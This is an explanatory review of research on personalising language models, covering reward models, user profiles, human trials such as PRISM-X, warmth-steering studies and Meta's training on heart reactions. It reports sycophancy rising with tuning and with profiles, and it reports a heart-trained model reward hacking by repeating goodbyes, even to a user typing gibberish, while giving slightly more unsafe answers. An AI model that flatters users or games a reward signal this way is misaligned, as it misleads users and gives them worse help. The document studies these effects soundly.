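Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts to a user without calculating new weights. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe its two parts in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. A network called the encoder summarises a user's earlier choices in a short list of numbers, z. Another network, the decoder, takes z, a prompt and a response, and predicts how much this user would like the response.

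The method builds on the variational autoencoder, a standard design in which the encoder outputs a range of plausible values for z. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the encoder for moving far from a starting range that is the same for everyone. The range for each person therefore departs from the shared one only as far as their choices justify.

Such an encoder has to approximate Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose there are two equally common types of user, and on certain pairs of responses 80% of one type choose the more detailed response, compared with 20% of the other. After a user chooses the detailed response once, the chance that they belong to the first type is 80%. If they choose it again, the chance rises to 94%, but if they choose the other response, it falls back to 50%. The encoder has to make these updates for types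 that nobody has defined in advance.

A new user supplies between two and eight choices, and the developer doesn't need to train anything further. But Barreto and colleagues point out that the published test used the same four artificial raters in training and testing, each of which judged only helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The method predicted 61.5% of their choices, and the reward-feature design predicted 61.6% under similar conditions. The test measures whether a model can identify which of four familiar types a rater belongs to, and doesn't cover prediction for unseen users.

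### Learning while the user chats

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with no information about a new user and leaves the language model unchanged, using a small reward network to steer it as it writes. For every request, the system writes two responses. It builds one by choosing, at each step, the word with the highest sum of the language model's probability and the reward network's score. For the other, it adds a bonus for words whose effect on this user is still uncertain, so that the user's choice between the responses is informative. The user picks one, and the reward network learns from that choice before a later request.

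GPT-4o simulated users with one of four tastes (creative, verbose, concise or uplifting). The researchers tracked scores over time in two settings, both with the concise taste. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices, peaked between 40 and 60, and then held steady or slipped. The system also tolerated errors in the user's choices. Reversing 30% of them at random lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649, while an untrained reward network scored 0.451.

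People can easily state any of these four tastes, which weakens the case for having them make 20 choices instead. With GPT-4o as the judge, T-POP's responses fitted the taste better than the plain model's in 94% of comparisons, compared with 89% for a prompt that named the taste. T-POP's lead over prompting was much larger when a separate reward model scored the responses, so the estimated benefit of the extra effort depends on the judge.

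### Prompting with a profile

The simplest way to adapt a model is to describe the user in the prompt. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) bases the description on a psychological questionnaire. The user reads 57 short portraits of people and rates how similar each is to them from 1 to 6. The answers measure 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security and caring for others. The researchers average the answers for each value and subtract the person's overall average, so a positive score means the person rates that value above their own average.

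Only some values matter to any one request, so a language model rates each value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1), and the system multiplies that rating by the user's score for that value. Suppose someone scores 1.2 for achievement, 0.8 for security and −0.5 for caring, and asks whether to accept a promotion in a distant city. If achievement and caring are central and security is partly relevant, the products are 1.2 for achievement, −0.5 for caring and 0.4 for security. The system then prompts the model to stress achievement and security, which have the two highest products, and to give caring less weight.

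The researchers had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. They also selected 152 profiles, as different from one another as possible, from a representative sample of 959 Americans. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each relevant value, and the researchers compared that ranking with the user's own, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o graded how well the reasoning supported the advice. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

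| What the model received | Agreement with the user's ranking | Logic (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full profile of 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The two most relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The two values, plus fine-tuning for each | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The demographics row fits the earlier finding that such traits predict little about most ratings. Using the two selected values worked better than using the full profile on both measures. In the last row, the researchers also used DPO to train a small add-on to the model for each of the 19 values, and switched on the two that applied. This gave the closest match and the weakest reasoning, although human readers marked the reasoning down much less than GPT-4o did, scoring it 3.88 against 4.10 for the plain model.

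The match was weakest for people who rank power, status and achievement highest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's default lean towards care and caution makes it harder to steer towards these values. If so, profile prompting helps least the users who most need it, those whose values are furthest from the model's default.

These experiments don't measure whether users would like the advice better. The researchers chose not to ask, because people's answers would reflect other qualities of the response as well as its fit with their values. They did ask 51 people to rate how strongly certain values came through. The two values that the prompt stressed averaged 4.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 for the plain model's responses. That difference is small and may be hard to notice. A person who prizes achievement might also want advice that reminds them of their family.

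### Eight ways to learn from the same data

Researchers usually test their own method on their own data, which makes the results hard to compare. Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the same three datasets, using reward models based on Llama 2 7B. The datasets differ in how much their users disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% differ from the majority | How often the majority's choice matches a given user's |
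|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 human raters | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the most accurate method was a reward-model version of the design by Li and colleagues, with its embedding per user and its mixed loss. It beat the second-best method, a separate reward model for each person, by up to 6%, because it could also learn from other people's ratings. The other methods were much less accurate, and the gap between methods reached 36% where users disagreed most. Putting a user's three most relevant earlier choices in the prompt was barely better than guessing, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the model.

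On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset with human choices, nearly all the methods performed about the same as the pooled model. The five raters mostly agreed with one another, so there were few individual differences to adapt to. This doesn't show that people in general agree as much, because the raters were paid workers following instructions on a narrow task, and instructions tend to produce agreement.

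The best methods for known users could not handle new ones, because they had no embedding or model for someone absent from training. The researchers therefore tested other methods using 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user. Borrowing the model of the most similar known user barely improved on the pooled model. Group preference optimisation did much better. It trains a small network across many users to predict some of each person's choices from a few others, so that it can learn a new person's taste from a few examples. With 30 to 300 comparisons, it came close to matching a personal model trained on about 100,000. But it failed to learn the known users' tastes in P-SOUPS, where users disagree most.

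One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed for this user, while a separate model worked well. The shared design had the best average accuracy but worked only partly for this user. It learns much of each person's taste from other users, which can mislead it about someone who usually disagrees with them. A developer who compares methods by average accuracy would choose the shared design and not notice this problem.

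Dong and colleagues also tested whether adapting a reward model to one person damages its other abilities. They took a model that already judged safety and reasoning well, fine-tuned it on one person's choices at a time, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with agreed answers. Its scores hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries. After training on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM, it predicted the user's taste better but lost up to 20% on safety and reasoning. A language model trained on the reward model's scores might lose more or less than that, since the test measured only the reward model. The loss is also a practical reason to adapt only style and similar matters to each person, as Gârbacea proposes, and to keep one shared reward model for safety.

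### What personal information does to the answers

Putting profiles and memories in the prompt does not retrain the model, but it has drawbacks. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model answered questions under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile of ten attributes such as age, profession, health and preferences, with excerpts from earlier conversations, and with both.

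They measured three things on scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better. An AI judge scored how well the response avoided needless references to the user. For requests for advice, the researchers listed about 20 possible suggestions, marked those that would be useful to each of 50 invented people, and counted the share that the response included. Another AI judge scored resistance to sycophancy, mainly by checking how far the response had drifted towards the user's views. The averages over the 13 models are:

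| | No information | Profile | Earlier conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids needless references | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Includes the useful suggestions | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

With both kinds of information, the scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points. The profile caused most of the drop. Some models did far better than others. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 97 for avoiding needless references, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. A profile also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 points on questions with one right answer in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. When the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite side.

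These falls are as large as they are partly because of the experiments' design. The researchers picked questions that a model can answer without knowing the user, and wrote earlier conversations that contained nothing useful, so personal information could only distract. In real use, the best answer often depends on who is asking. The sycophancy score also counts shifts towards the user's preferences, which personalisation is partly meant to produce. Wang and colleagues accept that some of this behaviour may be desirable, for instance in a companion app, and their human annotators' ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion to the measured harm. The missing suggestions are harder to justify, because the researchers counted only suggestions that suited the user.

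The researchers tried telling five models to consider first whether they needed the personal information, but this fixed only one of these problems. On average, the score for avoiding needless references rose from 53 to 91. The share of useful suggestions rose from 35 to 43 and resistance to sycophancy from 12 to 40, but both were about 81 when the models had no personal information. A model can easily stop mentioning someone's age or job, but the profile still affects which options it offers and whose side it takes.

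### Simulated users and stored choices

Most of the gains above come from simulated users, and they depend on how much disagreement the researchers built in. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) simulate each user by mixing the scores of ten published reward models in random proportions. Among 1,000 such users, the most popular of eight responses won an outright majority on only about half of the prompts. When they instead had a reward model judge on behalf of invented characters, the figure was close to 90%. Individual adaptation would look valuable with the first kind of user but almost pointless with the second. Zollo and colleagues offer their users for testing methods and do not claim that they closely depict human behaviour.

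Gains have been smaller with real ratings. Barreto and colleagues raised accuracy from 63% to 77% with 30 comparisons from each artificial user. Movva and colleagues, working with real raters, gained only about 1%, though on a different measure and by adjusting for a single preference. Artificial users are also easier to learn from. The ones Barreto and colleagues used always make the same choice from the same pair, and they care about exactly 13 things. PRISM participants sometimes gave very different scores to the same answer, and what they care about may change with the subject. Barreto and colleagues expect real people to benefit more from their method, because reward models trained on pooled ratings have already smoothed out individual differences. They may be right that real people differ more, but inconsistent choices would reduce the benefit.

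Stored choices avoid the problem of invented tastes, but they test only whether a model can pick the better of two existing texts, whereas an adapted model writes new ones. A model can match a user's choices and still write badly, as happened with the three workers who received empty summaries, which fit every choice they had supposedly made. When a language model judges the new texts on a user's behalf, as GPT-4o did for the PRISM participants, the result also depends on how well it imitates that person. About 60% of the time, GPT-4o preferred the personalised model's response to the one the participant had chosen. The new responses may have been better, or GPT-4o may have been following its own taste, and only the participants could have settled which.

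## Trials in which real users judged adapted models

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants to judge adapted models. In September 2025, 530 of the original 1,500 returned, almost two years after they had rated responses for the dataset. They came from 52 countries and earned £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes.

Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already tuned to general preferences. The pooled model was the base after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings together. The individually tuned model was the base after personalised DPO, which gives each participant a user embedding. The prompted model was not tuned on PRISM but had a description of the participant in its prompt. For the prompted model, the researchers randomly assigned each person either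 the base or a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and either a few demographic facts or a summary of the person's tastes written by GPT-4o from their PRISM record.

The four rounds each covered a different subject: anything the participant liked, their values, something controversial where they lived, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, saw the four models' replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four at once for at least two minutes, ranked them, scored each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription. Nobody could buy one, so the prices are hypothetical. The researchers relabelled the models and shuffled their positions in every round.

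| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Score compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

If the models were equally good, each would get 25% of first choices. Participants also picked the reply that felt most personalised to them. In 79% of rounds this was also their favourite, so people may call a reply personal partly because they like it.

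### How much individual tuning added

Most of the improvement came from tuning on PRISM at all. The individually tuned model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on a 100-point scale. The rankings imply that a participant would place it above the pooled model 51% of the time, give or take about two points. The figure for the same method had been much higher, at 62–66%, in the small offline test by Li and colleagues, which used GPT-4o in place of PRISM participants.

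Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 7% of conversations included an error message in place of a reply. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. Kirk and colleagues corrected for this statistically to get 1.46. In their robustness checks, the gap is 0.9 points if they drop the conversations with errors, and 0.4 if they drop every participant who saw one. The benefit of individual tuning in this trial is therefore about a point, and could be close to zero.

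Kirk and colleagues expected a model trained on people with conflicting preferences to suit each of them less well, but they found no sign of this. They suggest that people share enough preferences for most users to benefit from the same training. Another explanation they offer is that people with different tastes tend to ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn which style suits which kind of prompt. If participants raised the same subjects as two years earlier, the pooled model may already have been adapting to them without any information about who they were.

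The data may also have given a user embedding little to learn. PRISM's 50-word limit on responses hides differences in users' preferences for length and format, and a typical participant supplied only six conversations. PRISM-X can't rule out that a dataset with longer and more varied responses would leave more room for individual tuning.

The prompted model did worst, although its profiles took up 17 to 58 times as much of the prompt as a user embedding, which consists of ten learned vectors. Demographic facts and written summaries of taste did about equally well. The 70-billion-parameter model scored six points lower than the smaller one. These results are weak evidence against prompting in general, because the researchers used small open models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. The trial is also little guide to how well commercial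 assistants adapt, which they mostly do by putting information about the user in the prompt.

### Longer replies and more flattering ones

The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. Length strongly predicted the first choice, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57.

By these figures, the 49 extra characters in a tuned model's reply would multiply its odds of beating the base model by 1.25. The actual multipliers were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individually tuned one. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which would multiply its odds by 0.82, and the actual multiplier was 0.80. On this rough estimate, length accounts for most of the pooled model's advantage, more than half of the individually tuned model's,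 and nearly all of the prompted model's deficit.

Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding reply length to their statistical models. The individually tuned model kept a significant lead over the base model on every measure, while the pooled model's lead shrank much more. Individual tuning therefore seems to capture more than a preference for longer replies. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since longer replies can contain more information, but people's choices don't show whether they valued the information or just the appearance of thoroughness.

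The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score every reply from 1 to 10 on four traits, including relationship-seeking and specificity. Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity means giving concrete content instead of platitudes.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Effect of one more point on the 0–100 score |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
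| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | None |

The last column holds length constant. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution. By this estimate, greater specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the roughly seven-point lead over the two models without PRISM tuning, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Most users would presumably endorse the gain from specificity on reflection, but about a quarter of the lead comes from flattery and simulated friendship. These are correlations across conversations, so they can't prove that flattery caused the higher scores.

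The result supports the worry Lambert reports about letting people judge answers to their own prompts. Sycophancy also reinforced itself in longer conversations. When a user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply predicted a slightly more sycophantic message from the user.

### New subjects and new people

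PRISM had no conversations about emotional wellbeing, so that round tested whether the benefits of tuning extend to a subject outside the training data. They appeared to, as the individually tuned model led the base model by 6.0 points on the three familiar subjects and its lead was 0.7 points smaller on wellbeing. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 2.3, which rules out a collapse of the lead but not a moderate decline.

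Every judge in the trial had supplied some of the training data, so the trial did not test whether the models suit people who gave no ratings. This matters a great deal for the individually tuned model, because a new user would get the generic embedding, and nobody in the trial judged the model in that state. It matters less for the pooled model. On average, each participant contributed less than a thousandth of PRISM, so almost all of the pooled model's training data came from people other than the one judging it. Its success is indirect evidence that a model trained on some people's ratings also suits others recruited in the same way. But the returning participants had together supplied about a third of the data, and they were also the people most willing to do a second study. A proper test would need new judges, ideally including some who don't take part in paid online research.

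PRISM-X is also one of the few sources on whether preferences last. Between the two studies, the share of these participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. In 2023, each had written a short description of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. That is encouraging for methods that rely on old ratings, although people may be inclined to stand by their own words. When invited to edit the description, 47% did, mostly in small ways.

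### What people did and what they said

The researchers also recorded which model each participant wrote to first after the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each one. These implicit signals, which participants did not intend as judgements, matched their explicit choices of the best model in only about 30–39% of cases. With four models, chance alone would produce 25% agreement. Scores and stated prices agreed 72% of the time.

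Participants' behaviour pointed weakly in the same direction as their preferences. They were 1.14 times as likely to write first to the individually tuned model as to the base, and wrote it about 13 more characters per conversation, on top of roughly 180. They gave the pooled model no more attention than the base, although they clearly preferred the pooled model. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed most of the benefit of tuning.

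The set-up probably made participants' behaviour less informative than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers asked them to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, which would spread their attention across the models. Participants also could not leave for another product or come back the next day, actions that companies can observe.

### Simulated copies of the same participants

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the trial with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, description of an ideal AI and statement of values, and told it to play that person. In one version, GPT-4o read the four conversations the real participant had held, then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

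They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 on average for random rankings, and −1 if one reverses the other. Four models make six pairs. Without ties, a τ of 0.22 means the two rankings agree on 61% of pairs.

| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Kendall's τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user who read the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
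| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| The participant's own 0–100 scores, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 69% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |

The bottom two rows give the range in which a simulation could reasonably fall. Participants were not fully consistent with themselves, even within a few minutes, but they agreed with themselves far more than GPT-4o agreed with them.

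Averaged over everyone, the simulations looked much better. Both versions ranked the two tuned models above the base model and the prompted model last, and their estimates of the models' popularity had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the human ones. However, a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The version that read the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, reversing the human order on the comparison that matters most for individual adaptation, although the human difference there was also tiny.

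Some of the errors arose because the simulated user, a language model, was sensitive to the order in which the models were presented. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model as the best 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time. Human participants chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Studies that use language models as judges can reduce this problem by shuffling the order, as Kirk and colleagues did, but this only spreads the error evenly over the models.

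Simulated users also favoured familiar debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration and recent news. The real participants' messages were short and informal, and 90% of them received the lowest possible score for sycophancy. GPT-4o's messages were polished and agreeable, and the models under test responded to them with more flattery than they gave real people. Testing with simulated users can therefore change the behaviour being measured.

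GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that others have built better simulators. Kirk and colleagues' results apply most directly to the studies in the previous section, many of which used GPT-4o in one of these roles. The results make those studies weaker evidence of what a particular person would like.

### Which kinds of adaptation people accept

At the end, participants considered six ways an AI could learn about them. For each, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to say whether it would make the AI more useful, whether it would leave them in control, and whether they would be comfortable with it. These are the averages over the three questions:

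| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Written instructions from the user | 76 |
| The user's ratings of responses | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions or eye movements, recorded by a camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the top two methods active, because the user supplies the information on purpose, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Participants still found some passive methods useful. Chat history, for example, scored 71 for usefulness, close to the active methods, but only 58 for control. Physical reactions scored low for both usefulness (41) and comfort (32).

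Survey participants judged the methods from descriptions. They had just spent almost an hour giving ratings, which may have made that method feel familiar, and none of them had used an assistant that watched their face. People often accept in practice what they dislike in a survey, or the reverse. Still, they least liked the methods that required the least effort from them, so convenience alone doesn't make adaptation acceptable.

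### Five days of personal advice

PRISM-X measured reactions to a few minutes of conversation, while *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied daily use in a trial at Google DeepMind. For five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, with a set topic each day, such as setting boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the control group, the chatbot had no record of earlier sessions. In the memory group, its prompt included a summary of the earlier conversations. In the survey group, its prompt included a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.

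Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the control. But most of the changes over the week occurred in all three groups. The figures in brackets show the average rise per session in standard deviations, after allowing for differences between people.

| Outcome | Over repeated sessions, in every group | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Rose (0.19) | No difference |
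| Seeing it as competent | Rose (0.15) | No difference |
| Finding it useful | Rose (0.12) | No difference |
| Depth of conversation, by participants' own account | Rose (0.12) | No difference |
| Personal details in participants' messages | Rose (0.13) | Rose faster with memory |
| Willingness to follow its advice | Rose (0.08) | Lower on the first day in both groups |

By the end, people in all groups were also more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from a chatbot, and to tell it intimate things. Every participant used a chatbot, so we cannot tell how much of this change would have happened without one. The daily topics also make the change harder to interpret, because people may disclose more when discussing how to repair a strained relationship than when discussing what makes a relationship healthy, whichever day the conversation takes place.

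Personalisation did not affect how close people felt to the chatbot, how creepy they found it, whether they regretted sharing information, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a test of over-reliance. Its other effects were mixed. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built rapport. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had only instructions on how to personalise and no information about its users, so the wording of those instructions may explain the gap, as the researchers acknowledge in a note. The survey group's willingness then grew faster than the control group's, closing about half of the gap by the fifth day.

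The number of personal details in people's messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants did not report sharing more. The memory group averaged 3.3 details and the control group 3.0, a small difference that fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, people may not notice how much more they disclose to a chatbot that remembers them.

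After the week, participants in the control and memory groups also said they were less comfortable than before taking a problem to friends, acquaintances and experts. The survey group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot that recalls past conversations resembles a friend, while one that draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine and is harder to substitute for a person. That doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

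The difference in comfort with experts is the only effect of personalisation that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many planned outcomes. The results on following advice, personal details and attitudes towards chatbots came from exploratory tests without that correction, so some could be due to chance.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

A longer trial suggests that warmth has a stronger influence than memory. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user by applying a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one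 direction. Multiplying the vector by values from −1 to +1 gave five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could see earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. They preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth throughout.

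People felt 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended. This sadness, a sign of attachment, grew over the month, while the feeling that the model understood them declined. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model. Those who had used a warm version were more interested in AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to miss the model more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. If both trends were noise, about a quarter of people would show this combination, so the overall share means little and the comparison between groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations are also personal.

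Four weeks with a warm version of the model had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. A separate group who had only one conversation did about as well as the personal-conversation group, so the researchers suspect that personal conversations take time away from something better and do not cause direct harm. The comparison with the single-conversation group is less secure because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

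Giving the model access to earlier conversations had no effect on liking, helpfulness or wellbeing, and little on attachment. Participants did notice the difference, rating the model's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 with this access and 33 without. Memory also made people see the model as slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points, and AI in general as more conscious, by 4.5 points. The warm versions had larger effects on both, of 14 and 11 points. People even rated warm models without memory as 13 points more personalised than cold ones without it, so some of what users experience as personalisation is friendliness.

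In both trials, repeated use mattered more than giving the model information about the user. Closeness and usefulness rose over Google DeepMind's five-day trial, but over Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the feeling of being understood fell and judgements of helpfulness stayed level. The questions were not identical, and the models and topics differed. The early rise may fade with longer use, but the four-week trial gives no direct evidence of this.

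For preference-based fine-tuning, the most important finding is that warmth becomes less appealing over time. Raters usually judge a response soon after reading it, when warmth appeals most. Tuning on PRISM made the model more relationship-seeking, and participants favoured this after a few minutes. A month later, they might have valued it less and missed the model more. The increase was a modest 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, and nobody has measured what a change of that size does over a month. Both long trials personalised the model by adding text to the prompt, and no trial has followed people using a model tuned to their own ratings for longer than one session.

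### Where the limits might go

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) listed some of these risks before any of the three trials, in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They call the usual way of tuning models a "tyranny of the crowdworker" because it typically relies on fewer than 100 people. They see individual adaptation as a possible remedy and ask who should decide how far it goes.

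Their answer has three tiers. At the top, the law forbids some adaptations to everyone, such as a model that produces child abuse material or incites genocide. Below that, each company or developer community sets its own limits. One might let users build a model with far-right or far-left views, and another might permit only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, including style, reading level and what the model remembers. No tier can allow what a higher one forbids. The tiers divide limits by who has the authority to set them, whereas Gârbacea's "bounded personalization" divides them by subject.

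The 2024 paper lists six risks to individuals. The trials bear on all of them to some degree.

| Risk | Nearest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Sadness and reliance over four weeks | Rose with warmth, with little effect from memory |
| Treating the model as human | Views of the model over four weeks | Memory made it seem slightly more like a friend, and warmth much more so |
| Loss of privacy | Personal details in messages over five days | Rose faster with memory, on exploratory evidence |
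| Reinforcing a user's biases | Sycophancy in PRISM-X | Rose with tuning, but nobody measured users' beliefs |
| Profiling | Acceptability survey in PRISM-X | Low acceptance of psychological profiles, with no measure of harm |
| Effort of giving feedback | The same survey | The methods that take most effort were the most acceptable |

The evidence on bias is the thinnest. Sycophancy could plausibly cause it, but testing this would require measuring people's opinions before and after weeks with an adapted model. Kirk and colleagues also listed risks to society, including polarisation, unequal access, and misuse for fraud or propaganda. A trial in which individuals talk to a chatbot separately can't test these risks, because they arise from the combined effects of many people's use.

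The results also show a weakness in the three tiers. The 2024 paper treats style as the user's choice because changing it creates few risks for others. But warmth is a matter of style, and in the four-week trial it had larger effects on users than memory did. Users may like those effects at the time. The law, in the top tier, would not prevent them, and the middle tier leaves them to companies, which may profit when people come back more often.

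## Live products that learn from users' reactions

A company whose chatbot has millions of users could learn from them directly instead of hiring raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for doing this at Meta, on the grounds that hired raters follow researchers' guidelines, so their judgements may not match what everyday users care about.

Learning from users' reactions would remove several of the differences between rating and use. The people who react are target users, and they judge the current model's answers to their own requests. But users don't follow the company's guidelines, so a developer that wants the model to be safe and accurate has to train it for that by other means.

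### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, or they can give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han and colleagues tested how well each reaction predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week, after adjusting for first-day activity. Hearts had the strongest positive link with staying active, thumbs-up had a weaker one, and thumbs-down had a negative one. The researchers chose hearts partly for this reason and partly because a heart is hard to misread. The link does not show that more hearts make people stay, since people who enjoy the product will both send hearts and come back.

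The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the chance that a response gets a heart, given the response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, so they built a training set of a million responses in which 10% had hearts. The classifier scored a response with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

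For the final training step, the researchers combined the classifier with two reward models trained on hired raters' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three models, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

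| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts (offline) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But the model with 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness than the baseline, and both models trained on hearts gave slightly more unsafe answers. The helpfulness score reflects what hired raters like, so the drop shows that training on users' hearts moved the model away from raters' preferences, but it doesn't prove that users got less help.

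The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed, unlike in PRISM-X. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

Training on hearts also encouraged goodbyes, because people often send a heart to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model with the larger weight overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a feature that is correlated with good responses but doesn't make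 them good. Han and colleagues limited it by choosing the smaller weight and consider a full solution an open problem.

### Who sends the hearts

At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The two models trained on hearts collected about 1,097 and 1,280. The uncertainty range for the smaller gain runs from less than 1% to 19%, which is too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person sends many.

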